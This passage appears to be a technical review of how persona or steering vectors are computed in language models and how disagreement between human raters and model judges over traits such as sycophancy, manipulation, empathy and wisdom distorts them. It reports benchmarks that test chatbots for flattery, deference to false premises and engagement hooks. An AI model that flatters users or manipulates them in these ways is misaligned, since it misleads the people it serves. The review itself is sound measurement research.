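# Disagreement between human raters and language-model judges over evaluative traits, and its effect on the trait directions extracted from models

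## How a trait direction is computed and where the labels come from

A trait direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a behavioural trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), malice, humour or empathy. To find the direction, they compare the numbers the model computes on text that shows the trait with those it computes on text that does not. They then use the direction to look for the trait in new text, track it during training, or push the model's behaviour towards or away from it. Researchers also call these vectors persona vectors or steering vectors.

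The comparison needs two sets of texts, and a person or a model has to decide which set each text belongs in. Anyone can sort texts by whether they are written in capital letters, but when the trait is wisdom or manipulation, human raters may disagree with each other and with the language models that researchers now use as judges. How the disagreement affects the direction depends on which step of the procedure uses the judgements and on why they differ.

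### Activations, means and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in this work, has 32 layers. Each layer takes in a vector for every token, computes an update from it and adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is called the activation. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often average the activations over all the tokens in a response, which gives one point per layer for each response.

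The usual way to get from points to a direction is the difference of means. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, define it for a set $D_+$ of samples that show a concept and a set $D_-$ of samples that do not:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for sample $x$ at one layer. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share on average and leaves every average difference between them, including differences unrelated to the trait. If the manipulative responses are also longer on average, $v$ points partly towards length.

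Some researchers collect responses in matched pairs and average the differences within pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this gives the same vector as subtracting the two means. Where no matched negatives exist, Venhoff and colleagues subtract the mean of the whole dataset instead. This is mostly harmless. If a share $p$ of the dataset shows the trait, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means with and without it, the overall mean is $p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-$. Subtracting that from $\mu_+$ leaves $(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which is shorter than the ordinary difference of means but points the same way.

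Steering uses the vector to change behaviour. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative $\alpha$ should weaken it. If $\alpha$ is too large, the text becomes incoherent, so every steering experiment has to balance the strength of the trait against coherence.

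### From a description to a direction

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built the pipeline that most recent work follows, which starts from a written description of a trait and needs very little human labelling. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted it to find out how early in training trait directions form. They mainly used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints, and studied the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

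1. The researchers write down what the trait means. For the sycophantic trait this is "telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true".
2. They prepare five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair elicits the trait and its partner suppresses it. Raw pretrained models do not reliably follow instructions, so here each instruction is a sketch of a character called Alex. In one sketch Alex drops every opinion the moment he senses disagreement; in its partner he prides himself on intellectual honesty.
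3. They write 20 neutral openings, for instance one in which a friend asks Alex whether his business idea is as brilliant as he believes. Crossing 20 openings with five phrasings gives 100 prompts per trait.
4. The model under study continues each prompt, for at most 64 tokens.
5. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the situation and the continuation and returns a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present). A separate prompt asks it to score coherence on the same scale.
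6. The researchers discard every continuation that does not pass 50 on both scores.
7. They average the residual stream over the generated tokens at one layer, take the mean over the surviving continuations on each side, and subtract.

For steering, Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescaled the vector to a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. They chose 0.5 for three of the traits in OLMo and 0.3 for humour. They also built control vectors from the same texts after flipping each label with probability one half. These controls barely changed the trait scores, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. The effect therefore depends on how the texts are labelled, so it matters a good deal who or what labels them.

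### Label, filter and score

A judgement about the trait can enter at three places, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Human labels can define the two groups of texts from which a trait direction is computed. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, used existing replies to people seeking emotional support, which human annotators had already graded under EPITOME (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020). EPITOME splits empathy into emotional reactions, interpretations (showing that one understands the person's situation) and explorations (asking about it), and grades each at level 0, 1 or 2. For each of the three, Ha and colleagues subtracted the mean for 100 replies at level 0 from the mean for 100 replies at level 1 or above. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, used the same corpus but put only level 2 replies on the positive side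 and left out level 1. Nobody instructed the people who wrote these replies to be empathic or cold, and the annotators' grades alone determined which side a reply fell on.

A model judge can also supply the labels. Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate 500 reasoning chains for behaviours such as backtracking, where the reasoning model abandons one approach for another. They built their vectors from those annotations.

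In the pipeline of Chen and colleagues, the instruction determines the label and the judge only filters. A continuation is labelled sycophantic because the prompt asked for sycophancy, and the judge can discard it but cannot relabel it. The cut-offs vary between papers. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, kept positives that scored above 50 for the trait and negatives that scored below 50, and *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports the same rule. *Persona Matters* (2026) requires a score of at least 50 for both trait and coherence. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started from 240 traits and kept only those with at least ten pairs that showed a gap of 50 points or more.

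The same disagreement does more damage to a label than to a filter, and the arithmetic is short. Take $n$ responses on each side and one response with activation $a$ on the positive side. If a judge filters it out, the direction changes by

$$\frac{\mu_+ - a}{n-1}$$

which is zero for a response typical of its side. If a judge relabels it, the direction changes by that amount and also by

$$-\frac{a - \mu_-}{n+1}$$

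because the response now drags the negative mean towards itself. The extra term contains the whole distance between the response and the opposite side. Or take a judge whose scores have nothing to do with the trait and follow, say, politeness. As a labeller this judge produces a politeness direction. As a filter it keeps the polite positives and the blunt negatives, so some politeness gets into the vector, but the instructions still separate the two sides by the trait.

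When Moskvoretskii and colleagues swapped in a different model judge, the two vectors for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. Their instructions were extreme, though, and filtering might affect the vector more for a trait that the model cannot act out so plainly.

The filter design moves the judgement to an earlier stage, where someone writes the trait description and a model acts it out. If the writer thinks of wisdom as caution, the elicited responses will be cautious, and a judge with the same description will approve them. The pipeline in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates the instructions, questions and scoring rubric from one trait description. High scores then show that the responses match the description, but the pipeline has no step at which a reader who means something else by the word can object.

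Researchers can also use a judge's scores to choose among finished vectors. A pipeline yields one vector per layer, and each can be applied at any strength. Subbiah and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, on five questions each. They kept the combination with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75, then searched around it in steps of 0.1. GPT-4.1-mini, which had also done the filtering, gave the trait scores. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used the judge's score to classify the traits themselves. They count a trait as "natural" if the unsteered model already scores 70 or more and steering adds no more than 10 points.

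Disagreement at this stage does not change the candidate vectors, but it can change which one a researcher uses and what the researcher believes about it. Ha and colleagues chose their layer using a classifier trained on EPITOME annotations, then had GPT-5-mini score the same steered texts. For interpretations in Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, the classifier's score rose by 0.47 on the two-point scale, while GPT-5-mini's score changed by −0.005. A ceiling effect may explain part of the gap, since GPT-5-mini had already scored the unsteered texts at 1.775 out of 2.

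The scoring is also circular because, as Jisun points out, the classifier was trained on EPITOME labels and the directions it scores were built from them. If emotional language gets higher empathy labels, the direction will carry emotional language and the classifier will score it as empathy. Jisun concludes that only human evaluation could separate emotional language from empathy.

### Evaluative and descriptive traits

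Some traits produce more disagreement than others. In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her widowed father wants to move in with her, that her husband is against it, and that she has to answer tonight. She asks whether she should say yes. The chatbot replies: "You don't have to settle this tonight. Ask your father what he is afraid of, and ask your husband what he thinks he would lose. You may find that the question isn't yes or no."

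One reader calls the moving-in reply wise because it slows the woman down and sends her to the two people whose fears are driving the quarrel. Another calls it evasive because she asked a plain question with a deadline and got no answer. The two readers can agree on every fact about the reply, including that it has three sentences, suggests two questions to ask, and makes no recommendation. They disagree about whether withholding a recommendation was good here.

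Traits such as "makes no recommendation", backtracking, rhyme and bullet points are descriptive, because a rater can check for them without deciding whether the reply is good. "Wise" and "evasive" are evaluative, because calling a reply either one expresses approval or disapproval. Manipulation, sycophancy and empathy are at least partly evaluative.

Some of the clinical traits that Zeng and colleagues studied have a verdict built into their names. Their list of 17 ways a clinician might behave includes "premature reassurance", "excessive validation" and "over-pathologizing". To apply any of these, a rater has to know how much reassurance or validation would have been right. A psychologist sorted the list into seven desirable traits and ten undesirable ones, but considered one of the seven, "exploratory stance", desirable only in moderation. The moving-in reply is an example of an exploratory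 stance, and the disagreement is over whether it was the right time for one. Because only one psychologist sorted the list, we can't tell how far others in the profession would have agreed.

Evaluative traits are not always contested. Moskvoretskii and colleagues included "impolite" because they expected it to be easy to judge, even though the word clearly expresses disapproval. Disagreement arises when readers agree on the facts but weigh them differently.

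### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of responses to which two raters give the same label. However, raters can agree by chance, and when a trait is rare they can agree very often just by marking it absent in nearly every response.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement one would expect if each rater kept the same overall rate of yes and no but handed out the labels at random. Then

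$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Suppose two raters, A and B, each mark the same 100 replies as wise or not wise.

| How common the label is | Both say wise | Only A | Only B | Neither | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater uses it 50 times | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |
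| Each rater uses it 20 times | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Each rater uses it 12 times | 2 | 10 | 10 | 78 | 80% | 0.05 |

In the last row, the raters agree on 80% of all replies, but they agree on only two of the 22 replies that at least one of them called wise. The two raters' positive sets would therefore have almost no replies in common, and that overlap matters more for a trait direction than the 80% agreement.

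Agreement also depends on which items are compared. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that two people each agreed with the model judge on 91% of comparisons between a text the judge had scored below 20 and one it had scored above 70. These easy cases leave out the middle of the scale, where a reply like the moving-in one would probably fall. Kappa figures also depend on the task. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.62 between a model judge and the majority of three human reviewers. They compared 320 pairs of outputs, one steered and one not, and chose which showed more of a named quality.

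Kappa in this form handles two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, missing ratings and numerical scales:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The coefficient's subscript distinguishes it from the steering strength. On a 0–100 scale, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so ratings of 60 and 70 count for far less disagreement than ratings of 10 and 90. The coefficient's endpoints mean the same as they do for kappa.

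Jisun computed alpha for two model judges who scored the same texts on two aspects of empathy. Alpha was 0.70 to 0.84 for sharing the person's feelings, depending on which model had written the texts, and 0.44, 0.24 and −0.02 for understanding the person's situation. A low alpha can mean that the judges respond to different things in the texts, or that the texts hardly differ on the trait. In the second case $D_e$ is small, so ordinary noise in the scores is enough to make alpha low.

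### Why two raters disagree

Neither kappa nor alpha identifies the reason for the disagreement. There are four reasons to distinguish, and each affects a difference of means differently.

Random label error happens when a rater makes a slip, such as misreading the moving-in reply or clicking the wrong button, and would probably answer differently on another day. Formally, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class of the response.

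Labels are systematically biased when they depend on some other feature of the response as well as the trait. A judge that favours long answers might mark down the three-sentence moving-in reply but call the same advice wise if it ran to three paragraphs. Moskvoretskii and colleagues concede that their own judge may have settled preferences about how a trait should look.

Two raters differ in degree when they mean the same thing by a trait word but require different amounts of the trait before they apply it. For example, both might rate a reply's wisdom at 55 out of 100, but one calls a reply wise if it scores above 40 and the other requires at least 70. The two EPITOME studies differ in this way over replies at level 1.

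When raters differ over the sense of a word, they apply it to different properties. If one uses "wisdom" to mean the habit of looking for what lies behind a question and the other uses it to mean sound advice promptly given, changing the threshold would not reconcile them. Sycophancy is prone to this kind of disagreement because two raters could use the word for different facets of it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their sycophantic texts into three facets from earlier work: validating someone's emotions, being indirect about a problem, and accepting a false premise.

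Ha and colleagues extracted directions for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, all of which are parts of what EPITOME calls empathy. Across three models, the directions for emotional reactions and interpretations had cosine similarities between −0.25 and −0.32, and those for explorations and interpretations between −0.45 and −0.53, so both pairs were partly opposed. These were three separately named scales, so the result does not come from people disagreeing about what a single word means. It does suggest that if people understood "empathy" in these different senses, their labels could produce partly opposed directions.

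An agreement score cannot distinguish the four sources of disagreement. Suppose rater A calls 60 of 100 replies wise, and rater B calls only 40 of those 60 wise. The raters differ purely in degree, with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.62. The first row of the table has the same percent agreement and almost the same kappa, but there each rater has ten wise replies that the other rejects, which a difference of degree alone could not produce. The pattern of the disagreements therefore provides information that the coefficient does not capture. Asking the same rater twice also helps, since slips tend to change on the second pass and disagreements from the other three sources mostly do not.

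Two of the four, random error and bias, imply that the moving-in reply has a correct label and that the rater missed it. When two raters differ in degree or in sense, each may be applying their own standard without a mistake. Correcting a label then means deciding whose standard the direction should follow.

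## How far raters and model judges agree on evaluative traits

Published figures for agreement on manipulation, bias and similar traits range from barely above chance to almost perfect. Much of that spread comes from how researchers framed the question, which responses they chose and which coefficient they computed. Whether a trait is evaluative is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how far two raters will agree on it, although papers often describe the labels as inherently subjective, which leads readers to expect low agreement.

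### Flattery, deference and empathy

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found some of the highest agreement on evaluative behaviour. With advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, they wrote a code of conduct for chatbots and tested models for nine kinds of behaviour that it forbids. Raters need little judgement to recognise some of these, such as claiming to have a body or a hobby, but more to recognise others, such as flattering users or deferring to their questionable claims.

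In a first check, six annotators worked in pairs on 90 responses and answered yes or no to whether each response broke a given requirement. The paired annotators agreed on 88.9% of responses, a kappa of 0.76. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, a kappa of 0.71. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. A rough standard error for kappa with $n$ responses is

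$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

which gives the annotators' figure a margin of about 0.14 either way, so the sample can't tell 0.76 from 0.71. The pooled figure also hides large differences between annotators, whose individual kappas with the judge ran from 0.43 to 0.86.

A second study took 20 new responses for each of the nine requirements. The annotators' pooled kappa with each other was 0.73. Their kappa with the model judges was 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. On fabricated personal information, the annotators' kappa was 0.90 with each other and 0.95 with Claude. On deference, it was 0.57 with each other and 0.42 to 0.50 with the judges. On flattery, the annotators agreed well with each other (0.76) but poorly with all three judges (0.33 to 0.44). The judges agreed well among themselves about flattery (0.68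 to 0.82) on a much larger set of responses. With only 20 responses, the annotators' 0.76 has a margin of error of about 0.3, so a larger study is needed to confirm the gap.

For comparison, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports agreement on whether 235 answers were correct according to an answer key. Two of the study's authors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92, and GPT-4o agreed with them at 0.81 and 0.73. The annotators' agreement on flattery is lower than 0.92 but close to GPT-4o's figures on this much more factual task.

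Experts agree less on empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median reliability of 0.53 among three experts, both for a general empathy rating and for the emotional-reactions scale of EPITOME. The models' agreement with the experts was 0.29 to 0.55 on the general rating and 0.46 to 0.71 on the EPITOME scale. The experts agreed least, at 0.28, on fluency, which has little to do with values. Most of the replies were probably fluent, so there would have been little variation for the experts to agree on.

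### Questions about what a response does

Raters often disagree even when they only have to say what a response does, which suggests that disagreement doesn't come mainly from values. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how models reply when a user challenges their answer. One code records whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Two expert annotators agreed on this code for 69 of 100 replies, a kappa of 0.54. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, reached a kappa of 0.52 with the first annotator on 320 replies. Agreement was higher on whether the reply contained an explicit apology, with a kappa of 0.91 between the two annotators and 0.94 between the judge and the first annotator.

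Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked two people to score 100 responses on a five-point scale from strongly rejecting a restriction of rights to strongly endorsing it. The two gave the same score to 56% of the responses, for a kappa of 0.43, but 95% of their scores were within one point of each other. The low kappa therefore mostly reflects small differences in degree, and one person almost never saw an endorsement where the other saw a rejection. GPT-4.1, the judge, differed from either person by two points or more on only four responses.

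In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), five people labelled 30 responses about contested historical events. The judges in that study first decide whether a response is closer to the factual account or to a revisionist one. The five raters' agreement was 0.56 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa that corrects for chance differently. Ortu and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

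Agreement was lower still in the dialogue dataset UPHELD, which Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) describe in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. Five annotators compared a model's next turn in a conversation with the turn a professional scriptwriter had written. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation. Mean kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. None of the three ratings measures a behavioural trait, and two measure only how similar a pair of texts are.

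### Manipulation

For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students labelled conversations among several people for mental manipulation. Their agreement was 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The students found manipulation through anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to label, but had more trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A likely reason is that a denial is manipulative only if the speaker has something to deny, and the transcript may not show whether they do.

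*CogManip* (2026) compares human and model-judge ratings of manipulation in dialogues with language models. The human annotators used the scale very differently, and some gave total scores anywhere from 0 to 120, while the judge's scores lay mostly between 20 and 40. After every annotator's scores were rescaled to the same mean and spread, the correlation between judge and humans was 0.46 over 1,680 dialogues. *CogManip* presents this as strong evidence that the judge is reliable, citing a very small p-value, but with that many dialogues the p-value shows only that the correlation isn't zero. A correlation of 0.46 means that the two sets of scores share about a fifth of their variance. The rescaling had already removed differences in how strict the annotators were and how much of the scale they used, so most of the remaining disagreement must have other causes.

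### Wisdom

There appears to be no published figure for how far raters agree on the wisdom of a model's responses. The closest figures are for the explanations that people in forecasting tournaments give for their predictions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports on 850 pairs of raters who had scored at least 100 of the same explanations. On a five-point scale, average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation was 0.33.

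Raters would probably agree no more on the wisdom of a chatbot's advice if they were given only the word "wisdom", because the moving-in reply from the previous section, unlike a forecast, has no outcome to check it against. But this is a guess based on a related task, and raters might agree much more on a narrower question, such as whether the reply considers how the father and the husband each see the move.

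### The figures side by side

The table includes two more studies on factors discussed below. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares a judge with the average of three human raters on work that participants produced with a model's help. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compares the same judge's scores across different runs. A dash means that the table gives no figure for that comparison.

| Study and judgement | Raters and items | Coefficient | Human–human | Human–judge | Judge–judge |
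|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*: correct answer | 2 raters, 235 responses | Kappa | 0.92 | 0.81, 0.73 | – |
| Alnasser and colleagues: explicit apology | 2 raters, 100 responses (320 for the judge) | Kappa | 0.91 | 0.94 | – |
| Huang and colleagues: all requirements, first sample | 6 raters, 90 responses | Kappa | 0.76 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.49–0.72 (89,866 responses) |
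| Huang and colleagues: flattery | 6 raters in pairs, 20 responses | Kappa | 0.76 | 0.33–0.44 | 0.68–0.82 (larger set) |
| Ortu and colleagues: revisionism | 5 raters, 30 responses | AC1 | 0.56 | 0.72 (majority with majority) | 0.66 (full set) |
| Alnasser and colleagues: fate of the claim | 2 raters, 100 responses (320 for the judge) | Kappa | 0.54 | 0.52 | – |
| *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*: general empathy | 3 experts | Median reliability | 0.53 | 0.29–0.55 | – |
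| Samway and colleagues: endorsing limits on rights | 2 raters, 100 responses | Kappa | 0.43 | – | – |
| *SELF-PERCEPT*: manipulation between people | 5 raters | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 | – | – |
| Subasic and colleagues: content, style, reasonableness | 5 raters per response | Kappa | 0.33 | – | – |
| *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*: quality of forecasters' reasoning | 850 pairs of raters | Kappa | 0.24 | – | – |
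| *CogManip*: manipulation by models | 1,680 dialogues | Correlation | – | 0.46 | – |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*: quality of work | 3 raters | Rank correlation | – | 0.16–0.58 | – |
| *Rating Roulette*: answers on the benchmark MT-Bench | 3 runs per judge | Krippendorff's alpha | – | – | 0.27, 0.51 (same judge) |

The claim that raters agree little with each other holds for the ratings of forecasters' reasoning and, to a lesser degree, for the student labels for manipulation. It does not hold for flattery, where people agreed with each other but not with the model judges.

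### What moves the coefficient

Human raters and model judges usually agree more when the rubric is concrete. *PsychoSafe* (2026) scores models on how they refuse requests. Judges and humans agreed closely on whether a response refused and whether it pointed the user to outside help, but less on whether it was relevant or psychologically well grounded. Even a rubric that looks concrete can leave room for disagreement. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people and the judge used the same rubrics, and their scores had a correlation of 0.58 for image generation but only 0.16 for inventing acronyms.

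A rubric can also suit one judge better than another. Huang and colleagues revised theirs until Claude's verdicts matched their reading of each requirement, and they warn that other judges may apply the same wording differently. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of responses for "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for, while Claude flagged 49.3%. Subasic and colleagues found that a judge's correlation with annotators was slightly lower when it was given the annotators' instructions than when it was given a separately written prompt (0.36 against 0.40 for content).

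Trained raters tend to agree more, but the effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of the rubric that comes with it. Alnasser and colleagues used experts with a codebook, and the two people whose agreement reached 0.92 on correct answers also wrote the study. People who have worked on the same definitions have already settled some of the questions on which outsiders would differ. Their agreement shows that others can learn the definition, but it is weaker evidence that readers in general share it.

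The choice of items affects agreement at least as much. Huang and colleagues searched 1.4 million English messages to ChatGPT for cases in which the reply broke a requirement, and their filters left 1,047 candidates. They built the benchmark from messages that provoke violations, so violations are common in it but would be rare in ordinary conversation, where the same annotators would probably get a lower kappa. *CLAIM* (2025), which introduces a dataset of manipulation in courtroom dialogues, describes an effort to include only items on which most annotators agreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but agreement on the remaining dialogues will overstate agreement on courtroom talk in general. Testing a judge only on extreme examples also overstates agreement.

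AC1 largely avoids the drop in kappa that rare labels cause. For a yes-or-no label, let $\pi$ be the share of labels that fall in one class. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, while kappa sets it at $\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$ when the raters use the label equally often. Ortu and colleagues' three judges agreed 77.7% of the time, and 77.6% of the labels fell in one class, so AC1 is 0.66 and kappa would be about 0.36. Both figures are valid, but an AC1 of 0.56 can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.54. Kappa is the more useful warning for a trait direction, because it drops when raters choose different examples of a rare trait.

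Using fewer categories can raise or lower agreement. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa between the annotators rose from 0.54 to 0.67, because much of the disagreement had been about the degree of revision. But when the five-point forecasting scores were reduced to two categories, kappa fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Merging helps if raters mostly confuse the categories being merged. If many scores lie close to the cut, merging turns small differences into opposite labels and loses the information in the finer scores.

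Raters who differ only in where they draw the line for a trait should agree when asked which of two responses shows more of it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* used this format for its kappa of 0.62, though with concepts such as happy and sad that involve little evaluation. Comparison works badly when both responses are acceptable. In pilot studies for UPHELD, annotators could say whether a turn was reasonable but struggled to say which of two reasonable turns was more reasonable, so Subasic and colleagues kept the yes-or-no question.

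Finally, researchers can raise agreement by pooling raters. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports single-rater reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55 on the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from the responses and not from the raters. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

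so three raters at 0.5 give an average with a reliability of 0.75. Ortu and colleagues found an AC1 of 0.72 between the majority of three judges and the majority of the human raters. They compare this with the 0.56 between individual people and conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as human annotators. Pooling alone could produce such a gap. Suppose every rater, human or model, independently gives the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time. Two individuals agree on 68% of items, while a majority of five and a majority of three agree on 85%.

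### How a judge can match people and still be biased

A model judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of errors, so equal agreement doesn't justify treating it as one more human rater, as researchers often do. Suppose that, by a fixed standard, 50 of 100 replies are manipulative and 50 are not. Two people apply the standard, and each mislabels one reply in ten at random. On average they agree on 82 replies, a kappa of 0.64. A judge mislabels only the five shortest manipulative replies and the five longest non-manipulative ones. It also agrees with each person on 82 replies on average, with the same kappa.

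When more people label the same replies, they make errors on different ones, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. But the judge makes the same ten errors on every run, and all ten are related to the reply's length. So it helps to look at the replies on which people agree.

Alnasser and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those on which two human annotators agreed. In coding what happened to the model's original claim, the judge had looked about as good as a second human, with a kappa of 0.52 against 0.54. But it matched only 44.9% of the shared labels, or about 31 of 69 replies. Even if it had sided with the first annotator on all 31 of the other replies, it would have agreed with that annotator on no more than 62 of the 100, compared with 70.9% across the full 320. The two kappas therefore came from samples of different difficulty, which made the judge and the second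 human look more alike than they were. When the researchers reduced the code to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched 85.2% of the shared labels. Most of its errors were therefore about how far the model had revised its claim, which suggests that the judge and the annotators distinguished degrees of revision differently.

The same check is possible for flattery in the second study by Huang and colleagues, where the paired annotators agreed on 18 of the 20 responses. Claude matched 28 of the 40 individual labels. Because the labels were yes or no, Claude matched exactly one annotator on each of the two responses they disagreed about. The other 26 matches must come from 13 responses where the annotators agreed, so Claude contradicted both of them on the remaining five. The other two judges each contradicted both annotators on six responses. If the judges agree with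 each other on these responses as well as they do elsewhere, they mostly contradicted the annotators on the same ones, and a vote among the three would keep the errors.

In *PsychoSafe*, the judge scored psychological grounding higher than both human annotators did, by an average of 0.56 points for one and 0.94 for the other. Each annotator rated 50 responses, and one was a PhD student in psychology. The researchers suspect that the annotators judged responses against psychological theory in general, while the judge assessed what was reasonable given how little the user had written. They leave open which standard is better. If they are right, the judge and the annotators understood the trait differently, and the gap would look like judge bias if the human scores were taken as the truth.

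Running a judge several times detects only the random part of its error. *Rating Roulette* reports that judges' repeated ratings on MT-Bench were inconsistent, with an alpha of 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1. Ratings that vary this much between runs can't closely match any other rater's on single responses.

Agreement on overall results is also weak evidence of agreement on individual labels. Huang and colleagues' judges ranked 29 model configurations almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Yet GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave opposite verdicts on about a quarter of the individual responses. The rankings can still match because they average over thousands of verdicts and a strict judge is strict with every model. But a trait direction computed as a difference of means depends on which responses are assigned to each group, so these disagreements can change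 it.

Model judges tend to match human ratings more often when people agree with each other. Subasic and colleagues found that a yes-or-no judge matched the most common human answer on about 76% of items with only a plurality, 80% with a majority and 93% when all five annotators agreed. On a five-point scale, the figures were 34%, 38% and 63%. Some of this rise is probably due to easy items, because people agreed most on random turns and rephrasings of the scriptwriter's own turn, both of which were added as checks.

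*ACORN* (2024), a study of how people and models rate explanations, uses a different test. It replaces one randomly chosen human rater with the model and measures agreement again. If agreement stays the same, the model fits within the range of human labels, and if it falls, the model departs from that range. *ACORN* interprets a rise as a sign that the model leans towards the majority. On a contested trait, such a judge would score well on agreement partly by leaving out the minority's reading.

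## What random label errors do to a difference of means

Slips and misclicks are the simplest source of disagreement. They shorten a trait direction by a predictable amount. With enough responses they don't change its orientation, but with a few hundred they do, because the signal shrinks while the random variation between responses stays the same size. These results come from algebra, not measurement, and they depend on assumptions that real raters may not meet.

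### The direction as a covariance

Let $y$ be 1 for a response that shows the trait and 0 for one that does not, and let $p$ be the share that show it. The covariance of the label with the activation $a$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y,a) = E[ya] - E[y]E[a] = p\mu_+ - p\,\big(p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-\big) = p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The variance of $y$ is $p(1-p)$, so the difference of means is

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_- = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,a)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

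Each coordinate of the difference of means is also the slope from regressing that coordinate of the activation on the label, so old statistical results about misclassified yes-or-no variables apply directly to trait directions.

Now suppose a rater misses a share $m$ of the responses that show the trait and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that don't. Suppose too that the errors are random, so that within each true class they have nothing to do with the activation. The rater's label $\tilde y$ then averages $1-m$ in one class and $f$ in the other, and

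$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde y,a) = (1-m-f)\operatorname{Cov}(y,a)$$

Every coordinate of the covariance shrinks by the same factor. Dividing by the variance of $\tilde y$, a single number, rescales the vector again but does not change its direction.

The size of the change is easiest to see from the two labelled groups. Each is a mixture of the true classes, which *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) describes as a mutual contamination model. Let $q_+$ be the share of positive labels that are right and $q_-$ the share of negative labels that are right. The labelled positives have mean $q_+\mu_+ + (1-q_+)\mu_-$ and the labelled negatives have mean $q_-\mu_- + (1-q_-)\mu_+$. Subtracting gives

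$$\tilde v = (q_+ + q_- - 1)\,v$$

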